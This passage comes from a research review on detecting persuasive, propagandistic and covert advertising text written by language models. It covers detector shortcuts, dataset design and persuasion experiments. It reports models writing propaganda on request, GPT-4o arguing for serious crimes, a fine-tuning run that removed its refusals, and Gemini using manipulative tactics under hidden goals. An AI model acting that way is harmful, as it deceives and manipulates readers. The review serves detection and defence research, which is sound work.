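| JU-NLP's DeBERTa (first) | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.773 |
| Git Gud's DeBERTa (second) | 0.983 | 0.473 | 0.639 |
| Kim and colleagues' DeBERTa (third) | 0.945 | 0.479 | 0.636 |
| Organisers' MiniLM | 0.728 | 0.482 | 0.580 |
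| JU-NLP's first MPNet | 0.305 | 1.000 | 0.467 |

The last detector seems to have flagged nearly every answer. The third-placed detector caught fewer than half of the advertisements, although it had caught 92% of those from the team's own generator. Its precision was high and exceeded that of the organisers' detector, but the runner-up's was higher still, so we can't attribute this advantage to the neutral product descriptions.

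The organisers built a new version of the dataset, Webis Generated Native Ads 2025, for the competition. Several models wrote its 13,996 answers with advertisements, using five prompts, whereas the 2024 version used only GPT-4. About 31% of the answers in the new test portion contain an advertisement, close to the 30.5% implied by the last row of the table. The teams' detectors were therefore probably tested on these new advertisements, which would explain much of the drop.

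### New styles and new models

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such changes. The researchers trained seven detectors on the 2025 dataset, then had models advertise the same products in the same test answers in four new styles. Each style was either overt or covert and appealed to either emotion or reason. Both the original models and newer ones, such as GPT-5 mini, wrote advertisements in every style.

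The prompt for covert advertisements with rational appeals told the model to hide that it was promoting something. It also banned openings such as "for those", which removed one of the shortcuts from the earlier data. The table shows recall for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Advertisements like those in training | Overt and emotional, newer models | Covert and rational, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
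| Random forest (word-based) | 0.914 | 0.711 | 0.430 |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.627 |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 0.926 | 0.949 | 0.592 |
| BERT, word by word | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.905 |
| ModernBERT, word by word | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

Covert advertisements were harder to detect than overt ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 26. Emotional appeals were significantly easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28. Similarly, on Persuaficial, openly persuasive text was easier to detect than subtle rewrites.

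The last two detectors held up much better than the others. They label each word or piece of a word as part of the product's name, the advertiser's name, the rest of the advertisement or ordinary text. This may train them to detect a product and the company behind it, which remain in the text when the style changes. Their labeling did become less exact, with ModernBERT's F1 falling from 0.798 on familiar advertisements to 0.691 on covert, rational ones by newer models.

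Heineking and colleagues tested the detectors on unseen styles and generators, but reused the search answers and products from the original test set. They also inserted only promotional text, so a detector could succeed by noticing that a passage had been added. Inserting neutral sentences about the same products would show how much of ModernBERT's score of 0.989 depends on the promotion itself. They knew of no public dataset of real advertisements in model-written answers, so nobody could yet test the detectors on those.

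The 2026 edition of Touché, held in Jena in September, dropped the generator task. Teams had to detect advertisements, mark their exact position and remove them without damaging the answer. The organisers published the 2025 Webis dataset for training and withheld a separate test portion in the same format. Withholding it prevents teams from tuning their detectors to the test answers, but it is a weaker test of unfamiliar advertising than the one by Heineking and colleagues, which used new styles and models.

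## Detectors that learn who wrote a text instead of whether it persuades

Language models wrote all the persuasive texts in Persuaficial and people wrote all the others, so a detector trained on it could get every label right just by recognising machine writing. A detector that did this would miss a campaign speech written by a person and flag a weather report written by a model.

The zero-shot detectors could not learn this shortcut because nobody trained them on the data. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged only about 31% of the subtle rewrites of English news, although models had written all of them. Nobody appears to have trained a detector on Persuaficial and checked what it learned. Evidence on what such a detector would learn comes from comparisons of human and machine style, and from research on false news, where researchers have tested the same layout.

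### How easily a program can spot the machine-written texts

Modzelewski and colleagues ran the English texts through StyloMetrix, an open-source tool that describes a text with 196 numbers, such as its share of adjectives or its density of commas. Using only these numbers, they trained three classifiers to tell GPT-4.1 Mini's persuasive texts from the human originals. Each classifier combines many decision trees, which sort texts by a series of simple tests on the numbers. They trained on 70% of the texts and tested on the rest, keeping each original in the same part as its generated counterpart. The table shows F1 scores, where guessing would give about 0.50.

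| Generated texts | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Subtle | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Intensified | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Open-ended | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Both the human and the generated texts were persuasive, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by detecting persuasion. They may have used its strength, since the subtle and intensified versions differ from their sources in how strongly they persuade. The paraphrases give the best estimate of how well classifiers can recognize authorship alone, because the model had to keep the persuasion at the same level. Length probably contributed to the score on the open-ended texts, which are only about half as long as the human ones.

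The shortcut is probably at least as easy to learn as these scores indicate, because a trained detector such as RoBERTa takes the words themselves as input, and they contain far more information than 196 counts.

### The features that give the models away

To find out which features differ most, Modzelewski and colleagues compared each generated text with its own source and calculated the paired version of Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference. For one feature, let g be its value in the generated text and r its value in the human original. The difference for that pair is Δ = g − r, and over all pairs

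d = (mean of Δ) / (standard deviation of Δ)

Suppose the share of content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and the like) rises by 0.10, 0.20, 0.00 and 0.10 in four pairs. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.08, so d is about 1.2. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means about 84% of the generated texts have a higher value than their originals. A negative d means the feature is lower in the generated texts.

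A large d doesn't guarantee that a feature is useful to a detector, which never sees the original. A small but very consistent shift produces a large d even if the two groups of texts overlap almost completely. The classifier results are better evidence that the shortcut works, and d helps explain what the shortcut is.

These are the values for GPT-4.1 Mini, from 1,500 pairs for each method:

| Feature | Paraphrased | Subtle | Intensified | Open-ended |
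|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different content words, relative to length | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Different words of any kind, relative to length | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Share of content words | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Share of function words ("the", "of", "it") | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.73 |
| Repeated words | −0.75 | −0.76 | −0.82 | −0.85 |

To take an invented example, a person might write, "The plan is bad for the children and it is bad for the town," while a model would be more likely to write, "The plan harms children and weakens the town," which repeats less and conveys more per word. The same five differences appear under all four instructions, including the one to paraphrase a text without changing how persuasive it is, so they seem to come from the writer rather than the level of persuasion.

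Other differences depend on the instruction. Intensified texts use more superlative and comparative adverbs (d of 0.50 and 0.49). Subtle texts use "might" more often (0.45), put more of their words in plain statements (0.47), and address the reader as "you" less often (−0.40). These features have more to do with persuasion, but they can still mislead a detector. A detector trained on subtle rewrites labelled "persuasive" and ordinary human text labelled "not persuasive" may treat "might" as a sign of persuasion and flag cautious scientific reports.

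The hedging in Persuaficial evidently comes from the request for subtlety, since models don't always hedge like this when they persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models hedged less than the human persuaders and expressed more conviction. Part of Claude's advantage came from words such as "absolutely" and "definitely".

The generators also differ from one another. Llama's paraphrases have longer sentences than their sources (0.77), more commas (0.68) and fewer full stops (−0.54). Sentence length isn't among the 20 strongest differences between GPT-4.1 Mini's paraphrases and their sources. A detector trained on one model's texts may therefore learn stylistic patterns that another model's texts don't have.

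Modzelewski and colleagues say they did not try to separate the features of machine persuasion from those of machine writing in general. Doing so would require machine-written texts without persuasion, which Persuaficial lacks.

### How models argue when they write freely

In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) compared human and machine replies to 13,498 political and social posts on ChangeMyView. The human replies were the most and least upvoted direct replies to each post, all written before language models were common. The machine replies came from GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model received the post and was told it had one chance to change the poster's view. Programs then scored every reply on 301 linguistic features and 27 measures of argument quality.

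The models' replies resembled textbook arguments. They scored higher than people's on soundness, justification and explicit respect, and used more words associated with trust and anticipation. People more often referred to others in the discussion and asked for a justification, and they expressed more negative emotion. The models' replies were also more similar to one another than to the most upvoted human replies. Across the measures of argument quality, the scores of two models' replies to the same post had an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.25 between a model's reply and the most upvoted human one.

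A simple classifier distinguished human from model text with 98.1% accuracy using argument quality alone, and with 99.3% accuracy using all the features. Even argument quality can therefore indicate who wrote a text. Accuracy was lower on MAGE, a collection in which models continue a passage from its first 30 words. After retraining on that data with the linguistic features, the classifier averaged 81%, and 88% on the ChangeMyView part. Dönmez and colleagues suggest that the shared opening keeps the model's style closer to the human writer's. Similarly, in Persuaficial, paraphrases are harder to tell from human text than open-ended texts are.

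The two studies disagree on vocabulary, which is more varied in the machine texts in Persuaficial but in the human replies on ChangeMyView. Length is one likely reason, because the usual measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so it falls as a text grows and repeats words like "the". Paraphrases stay close to their source in length, whereas the human reply is much shorter than the model's in the examples that Dönmez and colleagues print. Length may not be the whole explanation, because the human replies also scored higher on a measure that partly corrects for it. The models in the ChangeMyView study were also older and free to choose their own arguments.

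Whatever the reason, a detector that learned from Persuaficial to associate varied vocabulary with persuasion would lean the wrong way on these replies.

Researchers are unlikely to notice such patterns by reading their data. Across 2,318 judgements in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers could not distinguish human-written news texts from those written by six families of models. Training a quick authorship classifier, as Modzelewski and colleagues did, is a better check.

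### What the shortcut does to detectors of false news

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, showed that detectors can become biased by learning who wrote an article instead of whether it is true. They trained detectors on celebrity news that included true articles by people, false articles by people and false articles by ChatGPT, but no true articles by ChatGPT. The larger version of RoBERTa recognised 99.9% of ChatGPT's false articles as false, and 78.0% of the false articles by people.

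The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. RoBERTa classified only 24.2% of the paraphrases as true, and none of the ten detectors got more than 58% right, although two of the researchers rated a sample and found the paraphrases about as readable and credible as the originals.

A second experiment comes closest to testing Persuaficial's layout. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) used similar data but varied who wrote the true and the false articles in the training set. The table shows the percentage of each kind of test article that RoBERTa classified correctly.

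| False articles in training | True articles in training | True, human | True, machine | False, human | False, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| Human | Machine | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 |
| Human | Human | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Half of each | Human | 80.7 | 19.5 | 75.4 | 99.8 |
| Machine | Half of each | 95.2 | 79.7 | 26.2 | 99.6 |
| Half of each | Half of each | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

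The first row has the same layout as Persuaficial, with "false" in place of "persuasive". This detector's accuracy would have been about 98.7% if the researchers had tested it only on data with that layout, but it was about 57% over all four kinds of article. Swapping the human and machine authors in the training data reversed the errors, and the detector then missed nearly all of the machine-written false articles.

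The detector in the first row did learn a little about falsehood. It flagged 99.8% of the false machine articles, so if it had relied on authorship alone, it would have passed about 0.2% of the true ones, but it passed 19.8% of them.

Other work has found that false-news detectors use a range of shortcuts. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) tests whether detectors rely on sentiment, style, topic or how predictable the wording is. When these features no longer matched the labels as usual, accuracy fell substantially, and some detectors' predictions became systematically wrong. In another test, a language model added misleading features to the articles. Detectors built on large language models stayed robust, while smaller trained ones did not. This favours zero-shot detection, though it doesn't help with the persuasion that zero-shot detectors miss.

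These mistakes affect ordinary writers as well as malicious ones. *CrisisFake* (2026), which concerns social media posts about disasters, points out that a genuine victim may use a language model to correct grammar or translate a message. A filter that rejects machine writing could suppress that message. A persuasion detector with the same bias might label an embassy's travel notice as propaganda because a model translated it.

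### Whether persuasion detectors would fail in the same way

The results for false news may overstate the risk that a persuasion detector will learn authorship instead. RoBERTa had few clues in the text to whether a celebrity story was true, so authorship was easier to learn. Persuasion is in the wording, so a persuasion detector has more genuine signs to learn from. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports that in earlier research, style features separated extremely partisan news from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, but false news from true news with an F1 of only 0.46.

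How much this helps probably depends on the generation method. Open-ended texts contain many commands and loaded adjectives, so a detector can learn real signs of persuasion from them, although the machine style is just as obvious. In subtle rewrites the persuasion is faint, but the StyloMetrix classifiers could still identify the machine-written versions with an F1 of 0.84 to 0.87. A detector trained on subtle rewrites is therefore the most likely to rely on machine style instead of persuasion, and these are the texts where zero-shot detectors most need a trained replacement.

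A persuasion detector, unlike a fact-checker, is also sometimes right to use style, because exaggeration is both a feature of style and a persuasion technique. Deleting every feature that differs between human and machine texts would therefore remove some of what the detector should learn. Su, Zhuo and colleagues tried this with a simple classifier for false news. Its accuracy rose from 47.3% to 53.9% on false human-written articles, but fell from 77.1% to 71.5% on true human-written articles and from 95.8% to 86.5% on false machine-written ones.

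### A balanced training set

Changing the data is more promising. For each of the 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive texts in a Persuaficial sample, researchers could include one human and one machine version:

| | Persuasive | Not persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 500 source texts | 500 texts without marked persuasion |
| Written by models | 500 rewrites of the source texts | 500 paraphrases of the non-persuasive texts |

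Half of the texts in each row are persuasive, so knowing the author no longer helps predict the label. Modzelewski and colleagues' material fills three of the four cells. The fourth, machine-written text without persuasion, would take one more round of prompting and some checking.

The false-news experiments show why training data needs all four combinations of human or machine author and true or false content. Adding false human articles to training data laid out like Persuaficial's raised RoBERTa's accuracy on those articles from 12.1% to 75.4%, but it still misclassified four fifths of the true machine articles. Adding true machine articles instead raised accuracy on those to 79.7%, but it still missed about three quarters of the false human ones. This suggests that adding human propaganda to a persuasion detector's training data would not stop it from flagging a model's weather reports,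 and that adding the weather reports would not teach it to recognise human propaganda.

With all four kinds of article, the detector did much better overall, but its accuracy on true human articles was only 66.6%. Human style was evidence of truth in the unbalanced data, and balancing human and machine articles removed that advantage. When Su, Zhuo and colleagues added ChatGPT's true articles to their training data, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 24.2% to 90.7% on true machine articles and from 78.0% to 84.5% on false human ones. They don't report the new accuracy on true human articles, so the second gain may partly come from RoBERTa labeling more human articles false, including true ones.

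Su, Cardie and Nakov also compared balanced training with training on human articles alone. The next table shows average results over true and false articles for the larger versions of five detectors. The researchers trained the detectors on celebrity news and also tested them on political news.

| Training data | Celebrity news, human | Celebrity news, machine | Political news, human | Political news, machine |
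|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human articles only | 77% | 80% | 56% | 74% |
| Balanced | 74% | 93% | 54% | 93% |

Balanced training greatly improved the detectors on machine text and slightly reduced their accuracy on human text. The balanced set seems to have replaced human articles instead of adding to them, so having fewer human examples may explain some of the loss. On human political news, neither kind of training made the detectors much better than guessing, though that test had only 97 false articles.

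Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training only on human articles when the test articles cover the same subject matter, because accuracy is then more even. When the subject matter differs, they suggest adding both kinds of machine text so that accuracy drops less. In the table, this holds for machine articles but not for human ones. For persuasion, training only on human text also prevents the detector from learning who wrote a text instead of whether it persuades, but it requires the labelled examples that researchers turned to language models to supply.

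### Making the non-persuasive machine texts

A balanced dataset can still contain a shortcut if its true and false machine-written texts are produced in different ways. In the false-news data, ChatGPT paraphrased whole articles to produce the true ones, but made up the false ones from a title and a short description. The false articles came out shorter, and Su, Cardie and Nakov note that their length alone might make them easier to identify. The detector may therefore have reached 93% on machine articles partly by recognizing how they were generated.

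Pairing Persuaficial's open-ended texts with paraphrases of neutral paragraphs would create the same problem. A fairer design would generate the persuasive and neutral texts with the same models and nearly identical prompts, and match their lengths.

Having a model rewrite persuasive paragraphs as neutral and neutral paragraphs as persuasive also removes differences in subject, because each subject then appears under both labels. Persuasive-Pairs already has rewrites in both directions, although its weaker versions are not necessarily neutral. The advertising datasets pair each text containing an advertisement with a matching text without one.

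Researchers need to check the neutral texts as carefully as the persuasive ones. *When Agents Persuade* tested its propaganda detector on articles that models had written without being asked for propaganda. The detector wrongly flagged none of GPT-4o's articles, 14.4% of Llama 3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral 3's. It had caught 99% of GPT-4o's propaganda, so it was not just recognising that model's writing. The 80 Llama articles it flagged contained an average of 2.6 persuasion techniques, compared with 2.2 in the Llama articles it passed and 1.2 in GPT-4o's articles. Some of the "neutral" articles may therefore have been mildly persuasive, and using them as neutral training examples would teach a detector to ignore those techniques.

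### Generators, splits and formatting

Those false-alarm rates also show why a dataset should include several generators. If GPT-4o had been the only one, the detector would have appeared to raise no false alarms on neutral machine text. Each generator should supply both persuasive and neutral texts. If Llama wrote all the persuasive texts and GPT-4.1 Mini all the neutral ones, the detector would learn to recognize Llama's long sentences instead of persuasion. Leaving one model out of training and testing on its texts would show whether the detector depends on the writing patterns of the generators it was trained on.

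Researchers can keep each source text and its rewrites in the same part of the data. They can also split the data by event, as *CrisisFake* recommends, so that no event appears in both the training and the test data. In the library example, all articles about the Sunday closure would stay together, even if different people had written them.

Detectors can also learn to rely on formatting. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) tested three public detectors of machine writing by changing only the line breaks. On one dataset, giving machine texts the line breaks typical of their own class reversed 41.8% of one detector's correct decisions. The detector had learned to treat line breaks as a sign of a human author, but in that dataset they were typical of machine texts. Persuaficial combines text from news sites, X and Reddit with passages that models returned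 in a fixed data format, so anyone training on it should first give all the texts the same layout.

### Testing for the shortcut

The simplest test is to measure accuracy separately on persuasive and non-persuasive texts by people and by models. A detector that has learned only authorship will flag machine texts at a high rate and human texts at a low rate, whether or not the texts are persuasive. One that has learned persuasion will flag persuasive texts more often than non-persuasive ones by the same kind of author. RoBERTa showed this pattern with false articles after training on human news alone.

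The human test texts should include some from a source the detector wasn't trained on. In the false-news experiments, the average accuracy of detectors with balanced training fell from 74% to 54% on human articles when the subject changed from celebrities to politics, but stayed at 93% on machine articles. A test of mostly generated text would have hidden that drop.

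## Models that write manipulative text on request, and what researchers publish

People who want to mislead readers can also make the requests described in the earlier sections. Many models comply even when a request openly asks for propaganda, and experiments show that model-written arguments can change people's opinions. Researchers therefore have to decide which of their prompts, texts and programs to publish.

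### Models asked openly for propaganda

*When Agents Persuade* used a small OpenAI model to reduce 1,000 news articles to one-sentence theses. It then asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 to write propaganda articles from these theses, and ordinary articles for comparison. All three complied. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write the propaganda. The seven models are now old, but the results show that refusals can differ even between models from the same company. Whether a model refuses also depends on how openly a request states its purpose.

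The researchers trained detectors on human writing to assess the models' output. One detector classifies whole articles as propaganda or not. Its training set had 485 propaganda articles, 350 of them from PTC, and 359 non-propaganda articles, 346 of them from QProp. QProp is a large news collection in which each article takes its outlet's label. Because outlet labels are unreliable, three experts relabelled a sample of the QProp articles by hand.

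The detector had an F1 of 0.98 on its test set. It may have scored that high partly by telling the two collections apart, because most of the propaganda came from one and nearly all the non-propaganda came from the other. The results on new text are more convincing. Three experts labelled 200 of Llama's articles, and the detector agreed with each of them at a kappa of 0.86 or higher. It flagged nearly all the propaganda by GPT-4o and Mistral but only 77% of Llama's, probably because some of Llama's articles were too mild.

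Six more detectors each checked individual sentences for one technique, with an average F1 of 0.82. The researchers dropped the results for "doubt" because that detector's labels often differed from the annotators' labels. The table compares how often the models and the human propagandists used the other five techniques.

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More than humans | More | More |
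| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | About 3 times as often | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as often | No increase reported | About twice as often |
| Name-calling | About as often | About a third as often | About half as often |

Llama and Mistral are less likely than human propagandists to insult an opponent, and more likely to announce a catastrophe or appeal to the nation. If a detector were trained only on articles by these models, its training data would contain relatively few insults.

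The figures for flag-waving may be too high. The researchers found that this detector reacts to phrases such as "our state" whatever the context, and that it flagged a sentence offering prayers after an earthquake. Models may simply use such phrases more often. In Persuaficial, Llama's open-ended texts contained words such as "our" more often than their human sources did (d = 0.60).

The emotional style probably comes from the request for propaganda. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farre, 2024) compared ordinary arguments by models and people in an experiment with 1,251 participants. The models' arguments had more complex grammar and vocabulary and more moral language, but emotional content did not differ significantly.

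### Training a model not to write propaganda

The simplest defence is a standing instruction telling the model not to produce propaganda. The instruction made no difference to GPT-4o, and the detector still flagged 99% of its articles as propaganda.

The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, or further training an already trained model on chosen examples. They built pairs of articles on the same thesis, one with propaganda and one without. A person wrote one article in each pair, and Llama 3.1 wrote the other. People wrote 447 of the 1,000 articles without propaganda and 553 of the 1,000 with it, so the model being trained could not learn much by favouring one kind of author.

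They compared three ways of training Llama on this material:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model only the acceptable articles, and trains it to write like them.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows it both articles in a pair, and raises the probability of the acceptable one relative to the other.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both at once.

For ORPO, let P(y) be the probability that the model gives to a text y, averaged over its words. The odds of the text are

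odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

If r is the odds of the acceptable article divided by the odds of the unacceptable one, training reduces the loss

L = −log P(acceptable) + λ × log(1 + 1/r)

where λ sets the weight of the comparison. Suppose the model gives the acceptable article a probability of 0.2 and the propaganda 0.5. The odds are 0.25 and 1, so r is 0.25 and the second logarithm is log 5, or about 1.61. If training reverses the two probabilities, r becomes 4 and the logarithm falls to about 0.22.

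The researchers then asked each version of Llama for propaganda on 250 new theses, using a prompt that was not in the training data.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two human annotators confirmed the result for ORPO. They read 50 of its articles without knowing their origin, and one judged a single article to be propaganda while the other judged none to be. The DPO and SFT versions used about the same number of techniques, but the detector flagged DPO's articles twice as often, so the number of techniques does not fully predict whether an article reads as propaganda.

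The experiment measured how much propaganda the retrained model still produced. It did not establish whether the model can still write a charity appeal or a campaign speech, which use many of the same techniques for purposes that most people accept. The defence also works only on retrained copies, and a propagandist can use Llama's original weights, which are public.

### Persuasion towards harmful acts

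In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models will argue for plainly harmful things. They instructed one model to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o played the sceptical user, and other models judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion, a refusal or neither. The 600 statements ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories, the removal of human control over AI, and serious crimes such as mass murder and human trafficking.

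Every model argued for the harmless statements, but o3, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet almost never argued for the serious crimes. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o in more than half. Claude 4 Opus tried more often than the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet, so more capable models are not necessarily more cautious.

When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to persuade someone to commit a crime, it tried in 59 of 100 cases. It refused every time they asked for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training evidently covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to persuade someone else to commit one. This gap matters for persuasive text in particular, because the person who requests it is usually not the person it will influence.

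The 59% depends somewhat on the judge. With five different judges and two models playing the user, estimates of GPT-4o's rate in its first message ranged from 56% to 74%. Three researchers also labelled a sample of messages, and the original judge agreed with the majority 84% of the time. But when the researchers asked for persuasion at one of 100 levels of intensity, the judge identified the right level only about 2% of the time. Dataset builders who ask a model for finely graded persuasion therefore can't rely on a similar model to confirm the grades.

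Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. After Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on data designed to do this, its refusal rates on the five kinds of serious crime, which had ranged from 9% to 39%, fell to 2% or less. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which screens the training data that customers upload.

### Manipulation without an explicit request

Models sometimes manipulate when they are given only a goal. Many of the chatbots in ChatbotManip did so when told simply to be persuasive.

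Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured this in a newer model, Gemini, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Google DeepMind, where they work, based the manipulation results in its Gemini 3 Pro model card on their method. They define manipulation as persuasion that circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason. They used a model to check Gemini's conversations about public policy for eight signs of manipulation, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one sign appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the researchers told it to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

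Neither figure predicts how a model will behave on another task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) measured how often six leading models manipulated in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, from negotiations to office work by AI agents. A model's rank in one setting said almost nothing about its rank in another, with an average rank correlation of 0.055. Manipulation depended mainly on the instructions and incentives when a model could gain by misstating its future actions, and mainly on the difficulty of the task when it could gain by misstating a fact.

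Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini as a chatbot that might manipulate the person it talks to. They did not assess the use of models to write manipulative text for someone else's campaign, which is the misuse closest to the methods used to create Persuaficial.

### Effects of a single message

Persuaficial's texts are single passages, so the most relevant experiments are those in which people read one message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. Some read an argument by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and a control group read a neutral text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. In two of the experiments, others read an argument by a member of the public.

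| Policy | Shift from a model's message | Shift from a person's message |
|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Four other policies, such as a carbon tax | 3.2 points | Not tested |

The shifts are relative to the control group. The models' messages persuaded readers about as well as messages by ordinary people did. In the experiment on assault weapons, about 94% of the people who read a model's message thought a human had written it. Readers also rated whoever wrote the models' messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers.

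All these messages argued for ordinary policies. *When Agents Persuade* cites an experiment that tested propaganda instead. Josh Goldstein and colleagues found that 43.5% of people agreed with a thesis after reading propaganda written by GPT-3, compared with 24.4% of a control group.

It is harder to establish whether adding a propaganda technique to a text increases its effect. Huang and McKeown asked crowdworkers to rate the plausibility of articles from PropaNews. Workers who said the inserted propaganda had strongly influenced them gave 29.2% of the "highly plausible" ratings. This figure relies on the workers' own accounts of what influenced them. An experiment would have to show some readers the article with the technique and others the same article without it.

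### Effects of conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, presents much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position, but some read a single 200-word message instead. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further than its message did, which implies that the message alone moved opinion about 7 points. The results for GPT-4.5 were similar.

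The researchers also compared eight strategies. An instruction to supply facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

The instruction to supply facts also made some models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% without it. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Anthropic's 2024 dataset, by contrast, the deceptive prompt worked best. Perhaps inventing evidence helps little when a writer can already supply plenty of real evidence.

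*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the most recent trial, which covered 18,978 conversations in 2025 and 2026. The models moved opinion about 14 points more on average than a chat about a non-political topic did. World-class debaters moved it 8.3 points, and randomly chosen members of the public moved it 4.7. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7.

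Much of the advantage came from volume, as the models wrote 294 words per message and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

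The table lists the main results, each measured as a shift on a scale of 0 to 100 relative to a control group. The issues, countries and control groups differ, so only large gaps between results mean much.

| Experiment | What people received | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | One message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | 2 to 4 points |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 | About 7 points |
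| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | A conversation with the same models | About 10 points |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | A conversation with mostly newer models | About 14 points |

These shifts fade. The 2026 trial followed up with participants five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. To keep its gains, a campaign would have to keep reaching the same people, and few may agree to a 14-minute political conversation with a machine outside a paid study.

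Not every experiment has found that models do better than people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a test, with 5,267 participants, of a chatbot against material from human persuaders on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was not consistently more persuasive, and the human material did slightly better overall. The result depends on which model and which human material the researchers choose, and the models in the 2026 trial are newer.

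### Overt and subtle versions

Nobody appears to have compared how subtle and intensified versions of the same text affect readers. Such a test would show whether the rewrites that detectors most often miss still influence people.

The nearest substitute is the rest of the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either read one-sided cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini had a hidden goal in both versions of the conversation, and in one it also had instructions to manipulate.

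On public policy, both kinds of conversation changed opinions more than the cards did. The two kinds did not differ significantly in their effect, although Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often in one as in the other. On investments, the instruction to manipulate made Gemini better at strengthening a view that the participant already leaned towards, but made no significant difference on the other measures. On supplements, only the conversations with that instruction got more people to switch sides than the cards did.

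Participants were less likely to end up agreeing in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where other people or groups were maligned. The appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, but these are only correlations, and Gemini may instead have used guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The experiment tests subtlety imperfectly, because Gemini hid its goal in both versions and manipulative replies are not always obvious. It suggests that adding manipulative tactics often makes a reply little more persuasive. In the e-book experiment described earlier, models sold less when they had to be subtle, which points the other way, but they also made less effort to sell. A subtle rewrite that keeps the whole argument of its source might lose less persuasiveness.

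### What to publish

Huang and McKeown released the PropaNews articles and the code for their detectors, but not the generator. They feared people would use it to write political disinformation, false medical information, misleading financial advice or fabricated legal evidence. This was a reasonable precaution in 2022, because rebuilding the generator from the paper would have taken skill and time.

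The decision also means that other researchers must rebuild the generator before they can use it to produce harder training data, which Huang and McKeown list as a proper use. They can study the released articles but can't easily test the method on other news.

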